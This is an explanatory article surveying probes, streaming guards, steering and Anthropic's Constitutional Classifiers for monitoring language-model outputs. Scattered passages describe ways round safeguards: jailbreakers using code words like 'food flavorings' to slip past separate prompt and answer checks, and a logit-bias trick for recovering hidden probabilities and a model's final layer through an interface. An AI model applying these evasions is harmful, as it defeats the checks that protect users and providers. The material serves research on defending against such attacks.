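The full list of logits normally determines the last hidden state, h. If h has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, the logits provide 128,000 equations for 4,096 unknowns. A probe therefore gains little from reading h when the full logits are available. It gains more from earlier layers, which can contain information that the model doesn't need to predict the next token. A probe also has a clear advantage over a program that sees only the top few logits.

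In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much information reaches the top logits. They showed pictures of three to ten simple objects to three models that process images and text, and asked yes-or-no questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. They then trained probes to recover other facts about each picture from the models' hidden states or logits. Probes on the hidden states recovered almost everything, including the colors of objects the question didn't mention. Probes on the logits of "Yes" and "No" mainly recovered things that could change the answer, such as added blur. Probes given more logits could also recover the sphere's size and material, and some facts about other objects.

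Logits still have practical advantages over hidden states. Each logit belongs to a readable token, so a developer can see that "Cannot" has become more likely, whereas a direction in the hidden states needs interpretation. Changing a logit also has a known effect on the next token. A developer who changes a hidden state in a middle layer has to measure the effect by experiment, because the change passes through all the later layers.

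### Detecting invented facts

Logits can also be enough to detect errors. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) uses the entropy at every token of an answer instead of only the average. For example, a ten-token answer with an entropy of 0.5 at every token has the same average as one with zero at nine tokens and 5 at the tenth. But the second answer has one very uncertain token, which might be part of an invented name. On eight question-answering benchmarks, the method did better than other methods that use one answer and no inner layers, and about as well as methods that need several answers.

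For long answers, probes have done much better than uncertainty scores. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to estimate the probability that each token belongs to an invented name, date or citation. On Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. Training small additions to the model's weights along with the probe raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90. The probes also far outperformed token-level entropy and perplexity.

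This comparison doesn't isolate the value of hidden states, because the probes were trained on labeled examples and the uncertainty scores used none. A classifier trained on the logits with the same labels would be a fairer comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 produced the labels using web searches, and they were also imperfect. In a test with planted errors, the labeling process found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

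### ShieldHead and other per-token probes

*ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) puts a safety classifier beside the output layer. Both take the same last hidden state as input. While the output layer computes the next-token distribution, the classifier computes the probability that the text so far is unsafe.

The training data had labels for whole prompts and answers but not for individual tokens. Xuan and colleagues first gave every token the label of its text. During training, they kept one average hidden state for safe tokens and another for unsafe ones, and gradually shifted each token's label toward that of the average closer to its own hidden state. This lets a neutral word such as "are" lose the unsafe label it got from its text.

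The table compares average F1 scores on three sets of prompts and two sets of answers. WildGuard is a full guard model from the researchers who made ShieldHead's training data.

| Guard | Prompts | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldHead on Gemma 2 9B | 79.3 | 84.3 |
| ShieldHead on Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1 | 79.7 |
| WildGuard on Gemma 2 9B | 77.1 | 82.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 74.1 | 81.5 |

ShieldHead matched or beat two much larger guards on Gemma, but on Llama it was worse than both at judging answers. It took 0.4 milliseconds per token, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 48 milliseconds to generate each token.

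The evidence for individual tokens is weaker. On 2,694 hand-labeled tokens from 30 conversations, ShieldHead had an F1 score of 84.7 and an accuracy of 78.0%. Because 65% of the tokens were unsafe, flagging every token would have given an F1 score of 78.6. The published figures imply that ShieldHead flagged about 94% of the unsafe tokens and about half of the safe ones. A service that stopped at the first flagged token would therefore cut off many harmless answers.

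Probes from 2026 add similarly little delay. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that its probes ran in under 1 millisecond, while generation took 50 to 500 milliseconds. *AERIC* (2026), a monitor designed to anticipate harm before it becomes explicit, increased the average response time of Qwen3 8B by 2.34% on 63 harmful prompts. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a probe that reads several layers and, at every token, updates separate scores for unsafe content and hallucinations.

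*Speculative Probing* (2026) argues that a simple classifier on the last token's hidden state can miss patterns that a classifier reading the whole sequence can find. Its monitor uses speculative decoding, in which a small draft component proposes tokens and the main model verifies them. After each verification, the monitor reuses the draft component's stored calculations, so it can use the earlier text without slowing the drafting.

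### Probes compared with guard models

In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared probes and text-based guards on the same answers from Qwen2.5 32B. The table shows the share of harmful answers each monitor caught during generation, how far into the answer the typical alarm came, and the share of safe answers with at least one false alarm. The rolling probe combines scores from neighboring tokens, while the last-token probe uses only the latest token's score.

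| Monitor | Harmful answers caught | Median position of alarm | Safe answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling probe | 91.3% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Last-token probe | 61.8% | 26% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming, 4B | 94.8% | 3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B tuned as a guard | 57.5% | 16% | 16.3% |

Qwen3Guard caught slightly more harmful answers than the rolling probe and caught them much earlier, but it raised more than three times as many false alarms and required about 760,000 times as much extra computation. On complete answers, its AUROC was 0.996, compared with 0.971 for the rolling probe and 0.982 for the best probe.

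The probes' thresholds were less reliable than Qwen3Guard's. Guan and colleagues chose thresholds to give a 5% false-positive rate on complete answers, but on new ones the rate was 5.6% for Qwen3Guard, 12.2% for the rolling probe and 19.0% for the probe with the highest AUROC.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found a similar problem with harmful requests. Probes trained on a base model still ranked requests well on later versions of that model, but a threshold chosen on one dataset didn't work on another. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so much of what they detected may have been alarming vocabulary.

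*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) explains that many streaming probes use the highest token score, so one technical word can trigger an alarm. Its probe reduces this problem by combining the scores of several segments, so that an alarm requires evidence from more than one part of the text. At a 1% false-positive rate, this improved detection by 35.55% over strong streaming probes.

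A small separate guard model can also score every token with little compute. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), released in November, replaces the output layer of a 0.8-billion-parameter model with a linear classifier. Its predecessor wrote each verdict as text, which would take a lot of compute to repeat at every token. The new version classifies every partial answer in a single pass and doesn't need the guarded model's hidden states.

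### Using entropy to decide when to steer

Next-token probabilities can also determine when to change the hidden states. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, tested this. Their steering adds a fixed vector v, with strength α, at one layer:

new h = h + mαv,

where m is 1 for tokens the method steers and 0 for the others. Steering every token damages the text, so they allowed each method to steer only a set share of tokens. All the methods used the same vector and strength and differed only in which tokens they chose.

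One entropy rule steers when the next-token entropy is high, and another steers when it has risen since the previous token. Eshraghi and colleagues compared these with random choice and with two rules of their own. Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP) steers the tokens whose hidden states point least in the wanted direction. Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS) also considers recent tokens. It steers with probability

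p₀ + κ₁e + κ₂ē, limited to the range from 0 to 1,

where e is how far the current token falls short of the target and ē is a running average of recent shortfalls. The constants p₀, κ₁ and κ₂ set the balance. Suppose they are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, and the current shortfall is 1. If this is a single lapse that has raised the running average to only 0.1, the probability is 0.32. If the text has been off target for a long time and the average is also 1, the probability is 0.5.

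The tests covered two models and three aims: less toxicity, more fear and more sadness. CFP and CLABS had the largest effects in all six combinations. With the smallest budgets, they changed the text two to three times as much as the entropy rules or random choice did. The entropy rules had the smallest effects.

The table shows how toxicity steering affected ordinary answers from Gemma 2 2B when the rules steered 20% or 80% of tokens. The win rate is how often GPT-5 mini chose the steered answer over the original. The original answers had a perplexity of 23.0.

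| Rule | Win rate, 20% | Win rate, 80% | Perplexity, 20% | Perplexity, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High entropy | 58.6% | 47.1% | 24.8 | 36.2 |
| Rise in entropy | 52.1% | 44.3% | 25.1 | 38.7 |
| Random | 51.0% | 43.5% | 25.6 | 39.9 |
| CFP | 53.0% | 52.2% | 23.1 | 27.8 |
| CLABS | 52.5% | 51.0% | 22.8 | 26.5 |

At 20%, the high-entropy rule had the best win rate but one of the weakest effects on the targeted behavior, so it mostly left the answers unchanged. This is plausible because entropy can be high when a model is about to write a name and low when it is about to write an insult. The result is evidence against using entropy alone as a trigger, but not against the full method that the entropy rules came from, which also uses a learned value function and compares several samples.

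### Stopping an answer partway

A monitor trained only on complete answers does badly on partial ones. *From Judgment to Interference* measured this drop in performance and trained its token-counting monitor to avoid it. The training set has 29,000 prompts and answers with a label for every token. A language model identified harmful sentences, and software labeled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in them as harmful. The monitor also learned to predict the label of the whole answer, which helps it judge where an unfinished answer is heading.

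The table shows F1 scores averaged over harmful and harmless answers, for monitors based on Qwen2.5.

| Size | Ordinary detector, complete answers | Ordinary detector, partial answers | Streaming monitor, partial answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| 1.5B | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| 7B | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

The streaming monitor stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average, and it stopped more than 80% of these answers within the first 30% of their tokens. The test answers came from the same collection as the training data, so the monitor may perform worse on unfamiliar material.

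The monitor checks one token while the main model generates the next. In a test where both models had 7 billion parameters, a check took 1.22 milliseconds and generating a token took 1.25, so the monitor added a delay of only one token. But because the models were the same size, running both would take roughly twice the computation of running the main model alone.

Raising the number of tokens that must be flagged as harmful to stop an answer from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. The count never resets, so longer answers are more likely to be stopped by mistake. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless token in 1,000, independently, and stops at the fifth flag would cut off about 0.4% of harmless 1,000-token answers but 56% of harmless 5,000-token ones. Counting only recent flags would avoid this.

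### Holding tokens back and rewriting them

Stopping after 18% of a 500-token answer means that the user may already have seen 90 tokens. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, instead delay the display slightly so that the software can replace unsafe text before anyone sees it:

1. The model writes as usual, but the software hides the latest 40 tokens in a buffer.
2. A guard model checks the whole answer, including the buffer, after every 20 new tokens.
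3. If the guard finds the answer unsafe, the software deletes the buffer and returns the model to its earlier state.
4. The model writes a new buffer with some form of steering, and the guard checks again, up to a limit of five attempts.

Contrastive decoding steers a model by subtracting an unsafe model's logits from the main model's. At full strength, each token's weight is its probability under the main model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. A nonsensical token that both models give a probability of one in a million then has the same weight as a sensible token that both give a probability of 0.5. DExperts avoids this because its formula keeps the base model's probabilities.

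CARE's own method, introspection, has the model criticize its previous answer, starting with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". This criticism becomes part of the answer and influences what follows. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B on BeaverTails. Quality is the win rate against GPT-4o, and waiting is the average number of tokens the user waits for, including the initial 40.

| Method | Harmful answers | Quality | Waiting |
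|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding throughout, no rollback | 6.55% | 0.01% | Not applicable |
| Rollback, then ordinary redrawing | 10.06% | 58.34% | 66 tokens |
| Rollback, then contrastive decoding | 4.57% | 49.63% | 58 tokens |
| Rollback, then ARGS | 6.59% | 56.20% | 61 tokens |
| Rollback, then introspection | 4.53% | 55.95% | 57 tokens |

Without any intervention, 12.28% of answers were harmful. Redrawing the last 40 tokens helped little, probably because the text before them already led toward a harmful answer. Steering with contrastive decoding only after an alarm avoided most of the loss in quality that it otherwise caused.

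Generating 57 tokens would take about 2.7 seconds, plus any delay from the guard, at the 48 milliseconds per token that Xuan and colleagues measured for an 8-billion-parameter model. A longer buffer works better than more retries. The harmful rate fell to about 1% with a single retry and larger buffers, at an average wait of 120 tokens, whereas extra retries with a 20-token buffer stopped lowering it at about 4.5%. Rollback can't remove text that has already left the buffer, so harmful text that the guard detects late still reaches the user.

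### Who can see the probabilities

A company that runs its own model can use any of these checks. A customer who reaches the model through a programming interface depends on what the interface returns:

| Access | Checks a customer can run |
|---|---|
| Text only | Guard models, agreement between several answers |
| Top log-probabilities | Approximate entropy, some first-token classifiers |
| All logits | MULI, full-vocabulary steering |
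| Hidden states | ShieldHead and other probes, hidden-state steering |

Fedzechkina and colleagues report that the interfaces of many frontier models expose the top 20 logits. That is fewer than the 100 log-probabilities per step used to steer GPT-3 with DExperts in 2021. The top 20 also leave out the very unlikely tokens that provide much of MULI's information.

One reason to limit access to a model's next-token probabilities is that they can reveal information about the input that the written answer doesn't. Fedzechkina and colleagues conclude that the final logits, the scores from which these probabilities are computed, reveal almost as much of this information as representations of the model's internals, at least for facts about the object in question.

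Another reason to withhold logits is that they can reveal part of the model. The model computes the logits z from the hidden state h as z = Wh + b, so someone who knows enough hidden states and the matching logits can solve for W and b. *HE-OFT* (2026), which proposes a private way to train models jointly, returns only the winning label for this reason. Users of a chat service don't know the hidden states, but the paper notes that researchers have recovered the final layer of a production model through its interface for a few tens of dollars.

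Customers who can change logits can get around a limit on how many log-probabilities they see. Suppose an interface returns the top 20 log-probabilities and accepts a bias for any token. A customer can add 30 to the logit of a token outside the top 20, which would usually bring it into the list, and then subtract 30 from the difference between its reported log-probability and another token's to recover the original difference. Repeating this for other tokens reveals the whole distribution. A provider could prevent this by reporting log-probabilities computed before adding the bias.

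### Anthropic's deployed classifiers

Anthropic designed its Constitutional Classifiers to stop jailbreaks that extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It trains them on synthetic examples based on written rules. The first version, published in 2025, checked prompts and answers separately. It increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic.

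Attackers got around the separate checks by having the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so the answer looked harmless without the prompt. Theoretical work also shows, under cryptographic assumptions, that a filter with much less computing power than the model it guards can't block every harmful request, because an attacker can disguise requests in ways that the model can decode but the filter can't.

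Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. A linear probe reads the hidden states of the guarded model at every token and keeps a running average of its scores.
2. If the average passes a threshold, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the prompt and answer together.
3. The software refuses if 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's logit is too high.

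The probe's training accounts for harmful answers that begin harmlessly. If two answers share an opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for the opening toward 50%. Cunningham and colleagues average the logits over 16 tokens and weight the loss at each position by the exponential of this average. This gives little weight to positions where the probe detects no harm and heavily penalizes confident false alarms.

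In a test on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe alone was almost as robust as the Haiku classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The errors of the probe and the Haiku classifier were more independent of each other than those of two ordinary classifiers, which helps explain why combining them worked better than using either alone.

The table compares four generations of the system. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

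| System | Relative computation | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompt and answer | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The large reduction in computation comes mostly from sending only about 5.5% of traffic to the second step. The improvement in refusals is smaller than it looks against the original 0.38%, because the older design refused only 0.073% in this table. The final system refused slightly more than the two before it. Its figure comes from a shadow deployment, a trial run alongside the live service, using a month of production traffic from December 2025 to January 2026.

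The evidence of greater robustness is encouraging but limited. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. At the oldest system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. No attack on the final system got detailed answers to all eight questions. The official testers of the system with two classifiers also found no attack that did this, but outside experts later did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

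OpenAI's safeguards also work in two steps, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast filter detects sensitive topics such as biology, and then a classifier that needs more compute checks the content. Anthropic's successor system uses hidden states and text, but not the guarded model's next-token probabilities.
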